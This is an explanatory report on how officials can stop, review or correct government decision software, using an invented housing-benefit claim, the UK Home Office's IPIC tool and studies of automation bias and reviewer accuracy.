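# Where people can stop or correct government AI: advisory and autonomous systems compared

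## Advisory and autonomous systems, and where a person can step in

Public bodies use software to help decide individual cases, such as who receives a benefit, which traveller the border police search, or how much help a job seeker gets. In some fields, the software makes the decision outright. Some of this software is artificial intelligence (AI) in the narrow sense, a model that has learned patterns from past data, but much of it only applies fixed rules that a programmer wrote. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, treats both kinds together in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). This makes sense when asking where an official can step in, since a wrong benefit amount does the same harm whichever kind of program computed it.

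It is more useful to sort these systems by what happens if no official does anything. An advisory system's output has no effect on anyone until an official adopts it, while an autonomous system's output takes effect unless a person intervenes. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) apply much the same test to any design in *Humanwashing*, a critique of loose talk about human oversight, asking whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or waits for a positive instruction. The labels don't depend on how sophisticated the software is, so a ten-line script that cuts off payments every night is autonomous, and a large language model that drafts recommendations for a caseworker is advisory.

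A reviewer is an official who checks an output before or after it takes effect. A reviewer can override the system by replacing its output in one case with their own decision. A halt stops the system, or one of its functions, for all cases at once. Reversal undoes a decision that has already taken effect and repairs its consequences, which can be much harder than correcting the file. A referral rule is a condition, set in advance, that sends a case from the system to a person. An intervention point is a moment at which a named person has the information, time, authority and technical means to change what happens. Many procedures involve a person at a moment when at least one of these four is missing.

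### One housing-benefit claim, run twice

An administrative decision usually passes through seven stages. The office takes in an application (intake), compares it with other records (data matching), works out what the rules imply (assessment) and makes its official decision (determination). It then carries out the decision, for instance by making a payment (execution), tells the person concerned (notice) and hears any challenge (appeal).

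Ilse Brandt, an invented claimant, rents a flat for €800 a month and earns €1,000 a month at a warehouse. Her city's housing benefit, also invented, covers the rent minus 40% of monthly earnings, so she should get 800 − 400 = €400 a month. Last month her employer also paid her €500 in back pay. The city's rules exclude such one-off payments, but its software, a rule-based program with no machine learning, uses the tax record, which shows only the €1,500 total. The software therefore calculates a benefit of 800 − 600 = €200. The payslip Brandt uploaded with her form lists the back pay separately.

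Suppose the system is advisory. Overnight, the software fetches the tax record, computes the €200 and puts it on a caseworker's screen as a suggested award. If the caseworker is ill for two weeks, the claim waits, and Brandt gets neither a wrong decision nor any money in that time. When the caseworker opens the claim, they can compare the €1,500 with the €1,000 on the form, look at the payslip and override the suggestion with €400. They can also accept the suggestion, which makes €200 the city's decision.

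In an autonomous system, the same software makes the same error on the same claim. During the night, the program computes €200, records it as the city's decision, queues the payment for the first of the month and sends the letter to the printer, all without an official opening the file. Staff could still hold the payment before the first if the city shows them the night's decisions and gives them a way to put one on hold. Otherwise, Brandt herself is best placed to notice the error, and she has to read the letter, work out that the income figure is wrong, and appeal.

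| Stage | What happens to Brandt's claim | Who can step in: advisory system | Who can step in: autonomous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Brandt files the form and the payslip | Brandt, or staff who help her with the form | The same people |
| Data matching | The software fetches a tax record of €1,500 | Nobody in the single case; officials who set the matching rules beforehand | The same officials |
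| Assessment | The software computes €200 | The caseworker, once the figure is on the screen | A caseworker, if a referral rule sends the claim over |
| Determination | An amount becomes the city's decision | The caseworker, who adopts €200 or overrides it with €400 | Nobody, unless a referral rule has stopped the claim |
| Execution | The payment goes out on the first | A payments officer, by holding it | A duty officer, by holding this payment; a manager, by halting all of them |
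| Notice | The letter goes out | The caseworker, before it leaves | Nobody, unless the city delays the post |
| Appeal | Brandt objects | An appeals officer, by reversal | An appeals officer, often the first person to read the file |
| If no official acts | | The claim stays open and Brandt waits | Brandt receives €200 a month |

The error occurred during data matching, where the two columns are identical. Even an advisory system does part of the work before the caseworker sees its recommendation. The EDPS points out that a recommendation already contains a series of intermediate steps, including the choice of which data are relevant.

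Some of those earlier steps take effect without anyone adopting them. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) describes systems that sort cases into streams and so determine what type or quality of human judgement each case gets. If the city's software had marked Brandt's claim "simple" and routed it to a clerk with two minutes per file, that sorting would have been an autonomous decision inside an advisory system. It is therefore better to ask what each function does without an official than to ask this about the whole product. A city might well let the same program grant awards by itself but only recommend refusals.

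A referral rule turns an autonomous system into an advisory one for selected cases. The EDPS gives an example much like Brandt's: a welfare system should recognise when income records conflict with the declared income, alert an operator and, where necessary, hand the case over. A rule that refers every claim where the form and tax record differ by more than €100 would have caught hers. But the EDPS warns that a system can register high uncertainty and still proceed because nobody built a mechanism for passing the case to a person.

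### Loops, gates and switches

Most public discussion describes human involvement in terms of a loop. A human "in the loop" takes part in each decision. A human "on the loop" watches and can intervene, but the process does not require them to. "Out of the loop" usually means that no one can intervene in time, though older research on automation used it to describe an operator who had lost track of what the machine was doing. Brandt's caseworker is in the loop, and a duty officer who scans the night's decisions is on the loop. In a city without such an officer, everyone is out of the loop.

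Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the loop metaphor. They trace it to the control of remote machines, where sensors feed a controller, the controller drives the machine, and the sensors pick up the result. A benefit decision has no such loop, because the award does not feed back to the tax office or the payslip. The metaphor also blurs the difference between being informed, as when a colleague asks to be kept in the loop, and being in control. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", modelled on "greenwashing", for descriptions that mention a human to make a system look safe without specifying what that human can do.

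*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) keeps the old terms but defines them by cause and effect. A person's involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without that person. It is corrective if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them. The paper compares constitutive involvement to a gate and corrective involvement to a switch. An approval gate for an AI agent (a system, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out several steps with software tools) is constitutive, because the agent must wait for a person's consent.

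The distinction separates systems that may look the same on a caseworker's screen, even down to the buttons. An established scale of automation levels places "the computer acts if the human approves" right next to "the human has a limited time to veto". Baum and Laux argue that the step between them is a change in kind. They seem to be right, as the example of the sick caseworker illustrates. Brandt's claim waits if the city requires approval, but if the city instead gives the caseworker 48 hours to object, the €200 goes out on the third day.

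A gate does not have to correct anything. Suppose the caseworker has 400 claims to clear in an eight-hour day, a little over a minute each, and a screen on which the only working button is "approve". No award leaves the building without the click, so the involvement is constitutive. But the caseworker cannot turn €200 into €400, and would hardly have time to find out that they should. Put a mechanical finger in their place and every award comes out the same. Baum and Laux's verdict on such a person is that rubber-stamping does not make anyone an overseer, however necessary the stamp. (Whether the law accepts the click as meaningful human involvement, which would keep the award out of the legal category of solely automated decisions, is a separate test.)

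A person's involvement can be corrective even when it changes no outcome. A duty officer who reads the night's decisions and finds them sound changes nothing, but would have stopped a bad one. Corrective involvement is hard to prove because it depends on what would have happened if a decision had been bad. An audit log, the time-ordered record of what a system and its users did, may show the same click for a caseworker who checked the payslip and for one who did not.

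Baum and Laux distinguish correction during operation from periodic review and from limits set in advance. For Brandt, correction during operation means that an officer holds her payment before the first of the month. A weekly batch review also counts, as long as nothing goes out until it is over. A quarterly review might find that the software mishandles back pay and lead to a corrected rule, which would help later claimants but would not change the €200 in Brandt's case. The €100 referral rule is a limit set in advance. Baum and Laux's scheme covers decisions still being made and how the process is run, so it is less useful for appeals, which reopen a single decision already in force. This is a large omission in public administration, because under an autonomous system an appeal may be the only time a person looks at the individual case.

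One person can hold both roles, as when the caseworker who must approve each award is also the city's safeguard against bad ones. Baum and Laux allow this but see a drawback, because someone who runs the process becomes familiar with it and loses some of the distance that a critical check needs. As part of their remedy, someone elsewhere in the hierarchy who does not process claims looks at the pattern across many of them.

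### How advice becomes automatic

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It is an old finding and is well documented in aviation. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that it is the only psychological bias the EU's AI Act mentions by name. They say it is hard to combat because its technical, psychological, social and normative causes interact.

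In Brandt's case, automation bias could mean that a caseworker never opens the payslip, or opens it, sees the line for back pay and still trusts the €1,500. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, define the bias for public bodies as overreliance on algorithmic advice even when other sources give warning signals, as the payslip does here. They distinguish it from selective adherence, where officials adopt the advice when it matches a stereotype. A caseworker who approves low awards for one group of claimants without checking, but double-checks them for another, does not trust the system too much in general, so a campaign against automation bias would not address the problem.

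Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the bias is especially likely with systems that work well, because it is then rational to turn to other tasks, so laziness doesn't fully explain it. If the last 200 suggestions were right, opening a payslip to check the 201st can seem like a waste of a minute. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) call this drift into complacency, over-reliance or undue diffidence "the control problem". Operators also lose skill. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the irony in 1983 that the more the automation can do, the less practice the operator has when something goes wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports emerging evidence that this also holds for users of AI agents.

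People do not always follow an AI system's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment with the American public and cadets of the US Military Academy in which both groups were more likely to disregard correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. How often reviewers catch a system's errors varies with the setting and has to be measured.

Where officials nearly always follow the advice, the distinction between advisory and autonomous systems becomes less clear. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls this quasi-automation, in which a human serves as a rubber stamp in an otherwise completely automated system. In one of his cases, border searches, an algorithm scores air passengers from their booking records and other data, and a police officer decides whether to search them. The officer is formally free to ignore the score, but Wagner argues that in practice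 the officer searches whomever the system picks out, partly because the police use each search to test and calibrate the system. His evidence is rather thin, consisting largely of conversations with people who know the field and a figure from Frontex, the EU border agency, that guards get an average of 12 seconds to judge a traveller. The mechanism is still plausible, and it does not depend on any psychological weakness in the officer.

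Wagner offers seven signs by which to recognise quasi-automation:

- The operator has little time for each case.
- The operator lacks the qualifications for the task.
- The operator carries heavy legal liability if the system fails, which suggests that the organisation wants someone to blame.
- The operator gets little support with demanding or distressing work.
- The operator has to adapt to the system, when it should serve the operator.
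- The operator cannot see all the relevant information.
- The operator lacks the authority to change the result, or hardly ever uses it.

A high rate of agreement with a system's recommendations is a reason to look closer, but it can't be interpreted without knowing how often the system was wrong. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That could mean that officers have stopped using their own judgment. But 95% would also be the ideal rate if the system were right in 95% of cases and officers departed from it in exactly the other 5%.

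The EDPS therefore recommends a "presumption of automation by default" where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The body that uses the system should treat it as if it were operating autonomously, and organise effective human oversight to match. This is a precaution. The EDPS does not claim that every recommendation tool is an automated decision-maker, and its paper offers no legal interpretation. For Brandt's city it would mean that, if caseworkers accept nearly every suggested award, the city should no longer count the caseworker's click as its safeguard. It should add the safeguards it would want without that click, such as a referral rule for conflicting incomes, a way to halt awards when a fault appears and a quick route to reversal. Some of these will turn out to be unnecessary if the caseworkers were checking carefully after all, but that seems a much smaller problem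 than relying on checks that nobody is making.

### Four conditions of a real intervention point

Whether the system is advisory or autonomous, a person can change the outcome only if they have information, time, authority and technical means. This list condenses several others, including one from Sterz and colleagues, who require causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and intentions that fit the role. Causal power corresponds to authority and technical means together, and a lack of time can remove both knowledge and power. Self-control and intentions are properties of the person that affect whether they will use an existing intervention point. They matter a great deal, since a reviewer who is exhausted, or whose bonus depends on throughput, may let errors pass even when the controls work. But a public body has to build the intervention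 point before anyone can use it.

The information condition is met when the person has enough information to recognise that an output is wrong and to know what to do about it. Brandt's caseworker needs to see that the €1,500 came from the tax record, that the form gives €1,000, and that a payslip exists, but does not need to understand the program. A screen that shows only "suggested award: €200" fails the condition, even if the payslip is three clicks away in another database, because nothing on the screen gives the caseworker a reason to look further.

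A reviewer needs enough time to make the judgement a case requires, not just to click a button. The EDPS compares checking that a photograph shows a person driving, which takes a moment, with judging whether it shows an offence. Confirming that Brandt's form is complete takes seconds, but sorting out her back pay may take a phone call to the employer. Under an autonomous system, a person has from the determination until the first of the month to step in, however difficult the case is.

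People with formal authority to override a system may still be unable or reluctant to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had the formal power to change the category. The EDPS reports that advisers had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. Smaller burdens can also discourage overrides. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may let an output stand when they doubt they could justify changing it. If Brandt's caseworker has to write a page to award €400 and nothing to award €200, the city has made the correct award more work than the wrong one.

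Technical means are the controls themselves, and they have to work. Sterz and colleagues call controls that only seem to give influence "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that malfunctions or a situation where nobody takes account of what the person does. A benefits office can create these without bad intent. When the duty officer presses "hold" on Brandt's claim, the letter stays in the print queue, but the payment system reads from a different table and still sends €200 on the first of the month.

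## Reviewing a recommendation before it becomes a decision

The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses an advisory system called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), whose review step is partly on the public record. IPIC searches immigration records and recommends what officials should do next about a person. *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, calls it a secretive AI tool and recounts a year of freedom-of-information requests for documents about it. The Home Office says IPIC is not a trained model, according to a 2024 *Decision notice* from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which ruled on which IPIC documents the ministry could withhold. The system applies "business rules", conditions that include or exclude a record, so on this account it is rule-based automation.

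IPIC first applies a rule to the widest possible pool of records. Managers can narrow the results to suit operational priorities. Officials then get a list in priority order and accept or reject each recommendation. Accepting a recommendation changes nothing by itself, because staff still have to enter the action in the main casework system. The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC recommends only which case a caseworker should take up next, not whether to grant an application or immigration bail.

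Officials review only the cases that appear on the list. The Home Office argued to the ICO that the rules should stay secret because people who knew them could make their cases "extremely low priority" and so effectively evade enforcement. If this is true, a case's place on the list has consequences before an official accepts or rejects any recommendation, and officials cannot use rejection to correct IPIC's failure to recommend a case.

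### What the reviewer sees, and in what order

A reviewer needs to see the underlying evidence because errors in the data carry over into the recommendation. IPIC draws on records about detention, health and vulnerability, and on location data from GPS ankle tags. Privacy International points to thousands of cases in which people were listed with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. An official who sees only "consider for return" can't spot such errors.

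The EDPS also recommends a confidence score and a rationale for each output. A statistical model can produce such a score, but 90% is informative only if about nine in ten outputs with that score are right. A rule-based program has no probability to report. In Ilse Brandt's housing-benefit claim, it would give the city the €200 figure with the same firmness whatever the quality of the tax record. For this kind of system, it is more useful to report uncertainty in the data, such as conflicting sources, an empty field or a three-year-old record. A message such as "Form and tax record differ by €500" would help the caseworker more than a percentage.

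Research on whether explanations reduce overreliance has had mixed results. The EDPS cites Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who found that they can, and Bansal and colleagues (2021), whose work suggests otherwise. It also describes an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) in which clinicians chose treatments less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Brandt's claim suggests one reason, since "40% of €1,500 is €600, and €800 minus €600 is €200" fully explains the award but repeats the error. The payslip is better protection because it comes from outside the system.

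For tasks that are not urgent, the EDPS suggests that reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's. Brandt's caseworker would read the form and the payslip and enter €400 before learning that the software had computed €200. The difference would prompt them to recheck the evidence. If they had seen the €200 first, they might never have opened the payslip. The office would also have a record of both decisions, which would help it distinguish an official who agrees with the system from one who merely defers to it.

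This saves caseworkers little time, since they still do the whole assessment themselves. An office could ask caseworkers for their own view before they see the score in a random one in 20 claims, and still learn how often they change their minds after seeing it and whether the change improves the decision. With IPIC, an official who opens a record on the list already knows that the tool proposes some action, because a rule selected the record. To use this method, the Home Office would have to hide the proposed action and mix in some records that no rule had selected.

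The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives the example of AI-assisted radiology, where some workflows encourage clinicians to form a judgement before they see the system's recommendation. It says this delay can reduce automation bias, but it also asks auditors to check which order works better in a given system. Asking benefits and immigration officials to record their own view first is therefore promising, but it still needs a trial.

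Small features of the screen can undermine a careful review. The EDPS warns that even the colours in which a system displays a decision can prompt hasty acceptance, and that too much information overloads the reviewer. Some faults are easy to fix, such as a green "accept" button next to a grey "reject" button.

### Twelve minutes or three

Suppose an agency's system produces 6,000 recommendations a day, and a proper check takes 12 minutes. Checking every recommendation would take 1,200 hours a day, or 160 reviewers working 7.5 hours each. If the agency has 40 reviewers, they can spend an average of only 3 minutes on each case, and that leaves no time for breaks, training or a phone call to an employer.

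An average of 12 minutes could mean that four cases in five take 5 minutes each and the rest take 40. The 4,800 simple cases would then need 400 hours of review and the 1,200 hard ones would need 800. Forty reviewers could not finish even the simple cases, so sorting the work by difficulty would not solve the agency's problem, though it might be useful in other ways.

If the 40 reviewers spend 12 minutes on each case, they clear 1,500 cases a day and leave 4,500. If those cases wait for review, the backlog reaches 90,000 after 20 working days. If the recommendations take effect without review, the agency is running an autonomous system for three quarters of its cases, even if its policy documents call the system advisory. The agency could also hire another 120 people or produce fewer recommendations. IPIC's managers can already reduce the number of recommendations by narrowing the list.

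Agencies that handle many cases often want to review only a sample. The EDPS accepts this as a practical tool but warns that such reviews usually come after decisions have taken effect, and that errors in cases outside the sample go uncorrected. It recommends samples that represent all affected groups, closer scrutiny where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and openness about the method. These rules are sensible for monitoring a system, but they do not provide an intervention point for people whose cases are not sampled.

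Reviewers who are short of time choose for themselves what to check. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that a language model had graded, a little under 15 seconds each. They had a sample solution, the answers and the model's marks. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the model's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline marks. Some focused on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a poor way to find errors.

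The workshops involved only four groups of three, and Faas and colleagues studied how people experienced the task, so their results do not show which approach catches the most errors. They do suggest that an agency should decide in advance which cases get a full check, rather than leave that choice to a reviewer with 15 seconds or 3 minutes. Participants asked for, among other things, a clear account of their responsibilities and some insight into how the AI reached its marks.

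### The cost of disagreeing

Privacy International reports that officials using IPIC must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group bases both findings on internal material that the Home Office disclosed, and argues that these differences push officials towards accepting recommendations.

The Home Office's description of IPIC to the ICO does not contradict this, but it addresses other points. The Home Office said that it encourages staff to reject a recommendation when the action is not appropriate, that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections, and that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect an irregular migrant. The ICO accepted that description and found support for it in the redacted user guides. But it was ruling on whether the Home Office could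 keep documents secret, and it did not measure how officials behave.

Both accounts could be accurate. Privacy International writes of "punishing targets and casework backlogs", and a target for finished cases can encourage reviewers to accept recommendations even where no acceptance target exists. Each of the 40 reviewers has 450 minutes for 150 cases, or 3 minutes per case. A reviewer who rejects 15 and spends four minutes explaining each rejection uses an hour on explanations and has 2.6 minutes left to read each case. A reviewer who accepts everything can spend the full 3 minutes on each case, or read at the same pace as the first reviewer and finish an hour early.

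Removing the explanation would be a mistake, because it shows the people who maintain the rules what went wrong. The EDPS expects that operators may have to explain a rejection. A better remedy is to ask for the same effort whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the recommendation, for instance one sentence and the document the reviewer relied on. Brandt's caseworker could hardly write "income matches the payslip" next to €200 without noticing the mismatch. Some reviewers would paste "evidence checked" 150 times a day, so the form should ask for a fact from the file, such as the monthly wage on the payslip. Neither Privacy International nor the EDPS describes a test of equal justification, so the case for it rests on the observation that people do less of what takes more effort.

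The longer window for changing a rejection may have an innocent cause, such as staff having already copied accepted cases into another system. Even so, reviewers have more time to change a "no" to a "yes" than the reverse, an imbalance that equal windows would remove.

Productivity targets need similar treatment. An agency can allow for the extra time it takes to reject a recommendation, or set targets for teams rather than individuals. The EDPS says that operators can influence a system only if they do not fear consequences for overriding it. It supports this with cases such as Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts, where targets rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy. These cases are good evidence that bad targets can do harm, but they give much weaker support for any particular replacement, and the paper describes no trial of one.

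The dispute over IPIC has since moved from secrecy to the tool itself. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* reports that the group complained to the ICO on 18 August 2025 about IPIC and a second program, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. Computer Weekly reported that the legal submission was 94 pages long and that the Home Office could face a ban on unlawfully using algorithms to recommend deportations. The two sides also disagree about what IPIC covers. According to Privacy International, training material mentions returns, bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, through which EU citizens keep residence rights after Brexit. The Home Office told the ICO that officials do not use the business rules to impose removal directions or set bail conditions, and in 2024 the ICO rejected the argument that the training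 guide showed a broader use. The latest confirmed position is from August 2025, when the Home Office was using IPIC and the complaint was before the ICO.

### After a disagreement

Suppose an official rejects a recommendation because the record belongs to another person. If the rule still matches the record, the system may issue the same recommendation the next night, perhaps to a colleague with less time. A single careless acceptance is then enough to move the case forward, even if every earlier reviewer rejected it. An agency can prevent this by blocking the recommendation until a relevant fact changes, and by showing the earlier rejection to whoever opens the file next.

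After accepting a recommendation in IPIC, staff must enter the action in the casework system. The Home Office presents this as a safeguard, and it does add a step that the action must pass through. Whether it adds a second chance to intervene depends on who enters the action. An official copying over their own decision a minute later has no new information, but a colleague with the file open and the authority to stop the action might catch an error such as a wrong photograph.

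A more deliberate check is to add a second reviewer, which the EDPS calls the four-eyes principle. It describes two forms. In the sequential form, one person decides and another confirms or challenges the decision, which suits high-stakes administrative work where there is time. In the parallel form, two people decide without knowing each other's view, so neither can sway the other. If each reviewer independently misses 30% of errors, only 9% of errors will get past both. If the second always defers to the first, the figure stays at 30%. Real pairs probably fall in between, even when they work in parallel, because a well-hidden error is hard for anyone to spot. The EDPS cites a 2010 paper by Schikora on bringing the principle "to the lab", but it reports no error rates to support its advice on administrative decisions.

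If an office sends a supervisor only the cases where staff reject the recommendation, it again makes disagreeing harder, and nobody checks the cases where staff accept it, which is where automation bias would appear. Reviewing a random share of both would take no more work if the total number of cases reviewed stayed the same.

Disagreements can also improve the system. The Home Office told the ICO that it checks all its data and business rules once a year, using random samples, so a fault that appears just after one check could last almost a year. Rejections could reveal it much sooner if someone with authority over the rules reads the reasons. If 100 caseworkers write "back pay counted as wages" in one week, the city can find the problem without waiting for an annual review. The EDPS recommends using such findings to update the system and train staff. It also recommends collecting reports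 from the people affected, who may notice errors that no reviewer can see.

### Test cases with known errors

Baggage screening uses Threat Image Projection to counter the complacency that a reliable system encourages. The technique inserts realistic but fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn at once whether they found or missed each one. The EDPS proposes it as a model for other kinds of oversight. The EDPS also suggests "awareness checkpoints", which are short tasks or questions that make an operator reassess the situation.

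A benefits office could put invented claims with known errors into the ordinary queue. This would keep reviewers alert and let the office measure how many errors they catch, because it would already know the right answers. It can't learn this from how often reviewers agree with the system's recommendations. If 40 reviewers shared 120 test claims a day, each would see 3 a day, or 60 in 20 working days. A reviewer who caught 45 of those 60 would have a detection rate of 75%, give or take about 11 percentage points.

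The method fails if reviewers can recognise the tests, for example by an odd reference number, or if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. The office must also ensure that a test claim cannot trigger a payment or a letter if a reviewer wrongly accepts it. The EDPS describes no trial with administrative files and gives no detection rates for baggage screening.

Training has somewhat firmer support. The EDPS recommends showing operators examples of the system's failures, and cites research on process control in which experiencing failures directly during training reduced automation bias. That research concerned operators of industrial plant, but applying it to caseworkers seems a modest step. Training should also make clear whether wrongly flagging someone or wrongly passing them over is the worse error in the task at hand. Where no objectively right answer exists, reviewers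 need criteria for a good decision.

Reviewers also need oversight. The EDPS recommends regular external audits that examine how far operators depend on the system, whether they have enough time, and whether the organisation welcomes challenges. It also takes up Laux's (2023) proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that overseers can be mistaken, biased or too close to the institution. Measures include limited terms or rotation for overseers, decisions by more than one person, narrow mandates, access to the courts, and published results from tests of the oversight. The EDPS adds that the approach may fail where the organisation's own norms are biased, since a new reviewer faces the same expectations as the last one.

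All these checks compete for the same hours. In the example of 6,000 recommendations a day at 12 minutes each, the costs are as follows, without the time needed to settle disagreements between reviewers:

| Review design | Hours per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer per case | 1,200 | 160 |
| The same, plus 120 test cases | 1,224 | 164 |
| The same, plus one minute of written reasons for every case, accepted or rejected | 1,300 | 174 |
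| The same, plus an independent second review of one case in ten | 1,320 | 176 |
| Two independent reviewers for every case | 2,400 | 320 |

The agency with 40 reviewers doesn't have enough hours for even the first row. It does have time for the test cases, which at 3 minutes each would take 6 of its 300 hours. Within a month, it would have an estimate of how many of the planted errors a three-minute review misses. That estimate would support a request for more staff better than a count of the recommendations its reviewers had clicked through.

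## How often human reviewers catch the system's errors

Planted test claims measure how many of a system's errors reviewers catch. To know whether review leaves fewer wrong decisions overall, an office needs two more numbers, namely how often the system is wrong in the first place and how often reviewers overturn an output that was right. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. Then:

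errors after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

override rate = ed + (1 − e)f

Suppose a city decides 1,000 housing-benefit claims using software that gets 10% of them wrong, and its caseworkers correct 30% of the errors but overturn 2% of the correct decisions. They fix 30 of the 100 errors and spoil 18 of the 900 correct decisions, leaving 88 wrong decisions (8.8%), so review helps a little. Now suppose the city improves the software until it gets only 2% of claims wrong. The same caseworkers fix 6 of the 20 errors and spoil about 20 of the 980 correct decisions, leaving about 34 wrong decisions (3.4%), compared with 20 if there had been no review.

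Review reduces errors only if caseworkers correct more mistakes (ed) than they introduce ((1 − e)f), which requires the software's error rate, e, to be larger than f/(d + f). For these caseworkers the threshold is 0.02/0.32, or 6.25%. Below it, the city would make fewer mistakes by paying whatever the software computed. Caseworkers could still help by reviewing only the claims where the form and the tax record conflict, since the software's error rate on those claims is probably far above 6.25%.

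The formula counts all errors equally, although underpaying a tenant by €200 a month does more harm than overpaying one by €10. It also treats any change to a wrong output as a correction, although a real caseworker might replace Brandt's €200 with €300. And d may fall below 30% as the software improves, because reviewers become complacent when a system is reliable.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, separates over-reliance, which means accepting incorrect advice, from under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance is 1 − d and under-reliance is f. A single override rate mixes the two. The 95% agreement rate for Spain's VioGén, for instance, is an override rate of 5%. If a system of this kind were wrong in 10% of cases (an assumption for the sake of the example), then 50 overrides in 1,000 cases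 could mean any of the following:

| Reviewers | System errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override only when the system is wrong | 50 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 50 |
| Are right in three overrides out of five | 30 of 100 | 20 of 900 | 90 |
| Override at random | 5 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 140 |

An override rate is even harder to interpret where managers forbid overrides, as some did in Poland's employment offices. In such an office, d and f are both zero, so the final error rate equals the algorithm's. A low override rate would reflect the managers' orders, however good or bad the algorithm was.

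### Caseworkers and a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in Los Angeles that comes close to measuring d and f for benefits work. The participants were 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations that help people with SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. They advise applicants but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules without looking anything up. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so the chatbot was right 53% of the time for some caseworkers and always right for others.

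To compare correct and incorrect suggestions fairly, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions that some participants had seen with an incorrect suggestion. Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 38% of these correctly. Those with a chatbot got 72.9% right when its suggestion was correct and 18.5% when it was incorrect. If we treat the caseworkers as reviewers of the chatbot, d is 18.5% and f is about 27%. The threshold is then 59%, which is the share of such questions the chatbot would have to get wrong before the caseworkers' changes did more good than harm.

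Most of the 35 questions were hard, which partly explains the high f, because someone who doesn't know the rule will sometimes reject a correct answer. The results on the easy questions are more worrying. Caseworkers got 75% of these right on their own but only about 30% when they saw a wrong suggestion, so many people who could have found the answer themselves accepted the error.

Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy also had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They reported following it about 70% of the time, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. It seems reasonable to treat d and f as fixed over 45 questions, but they could change over months of daily use.

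Caseworkers with the best chatbots, which were right 96% to 100% of the time, scored 76% on the whole test. They would have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this gap the "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust. But the control group scored 49%, so these chatbots cut errors by about half. Whether this is a success depends on whether the office would otherwise have used the chatbot or the caseworkers alone.

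The test differs from ordinary casework. Only 4% of participants said they were very familiar with the material, and government eligibility workers have more training in SNAP. About 37% failed a check of whether they were reading the instructions carefully. The researchers kept them in the main results because real caseworkers are distracted too. Excluding them did not change the direction of the results.

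A reviewer can also put off answering and look for more evidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment in which 876 participants were shown AI advice they hadn't asked for. The advice reduced the rate at which people suspended judgement by 33 percentage points, and raising the stakes did not significantly change this effect. Accuracy fell by 20 points when nothing was at stake and by about 13 when something was. The loss of accuracy depends on how much of the advice is wrong, so it won't carry over to another system. The drop in suspended judgement matters more for a benefits office, because a caseworker who feels sure of Brandt's income won't ring her employer to check.

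### Better than what?

The wider research compares people using AI with people alone and AI alone. Wilson and colleagues summarise Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of more than a hundred such studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision-making tasks. The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but combining them improved performance when it was not.

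These comparisons don't support Wilson and colleagues' conclusion that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. As a model improves, the gap between it and the people who use it can widen even while their decisions get better. This happened in Los Angeles, where caseworkers scored 57% with the worst group of chatbots and 76% with the best. The meta-analysis does suggest that an agency should not expect a reviewer to add accuracy merely because a person and a machine have different strengths.

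Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built a language-model tool for Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims. It suggests topics that need more investigation and drafts questions for the claimant or the employer, which the official can edit or delete. Officials tried it on real past claims in a secure copy of their working environment, and a quality-assurance team judged the results. The officials rated the tool highly, and the questions were much better than those in the historical files. But a randomly chosen control group, working in the same test environment without AI, did just as well and just as fast. The tool may have made officials' work more uniform. Without the control group, the state would probably have compared the results with the historical files and credited the tool with a large improvement in quality.

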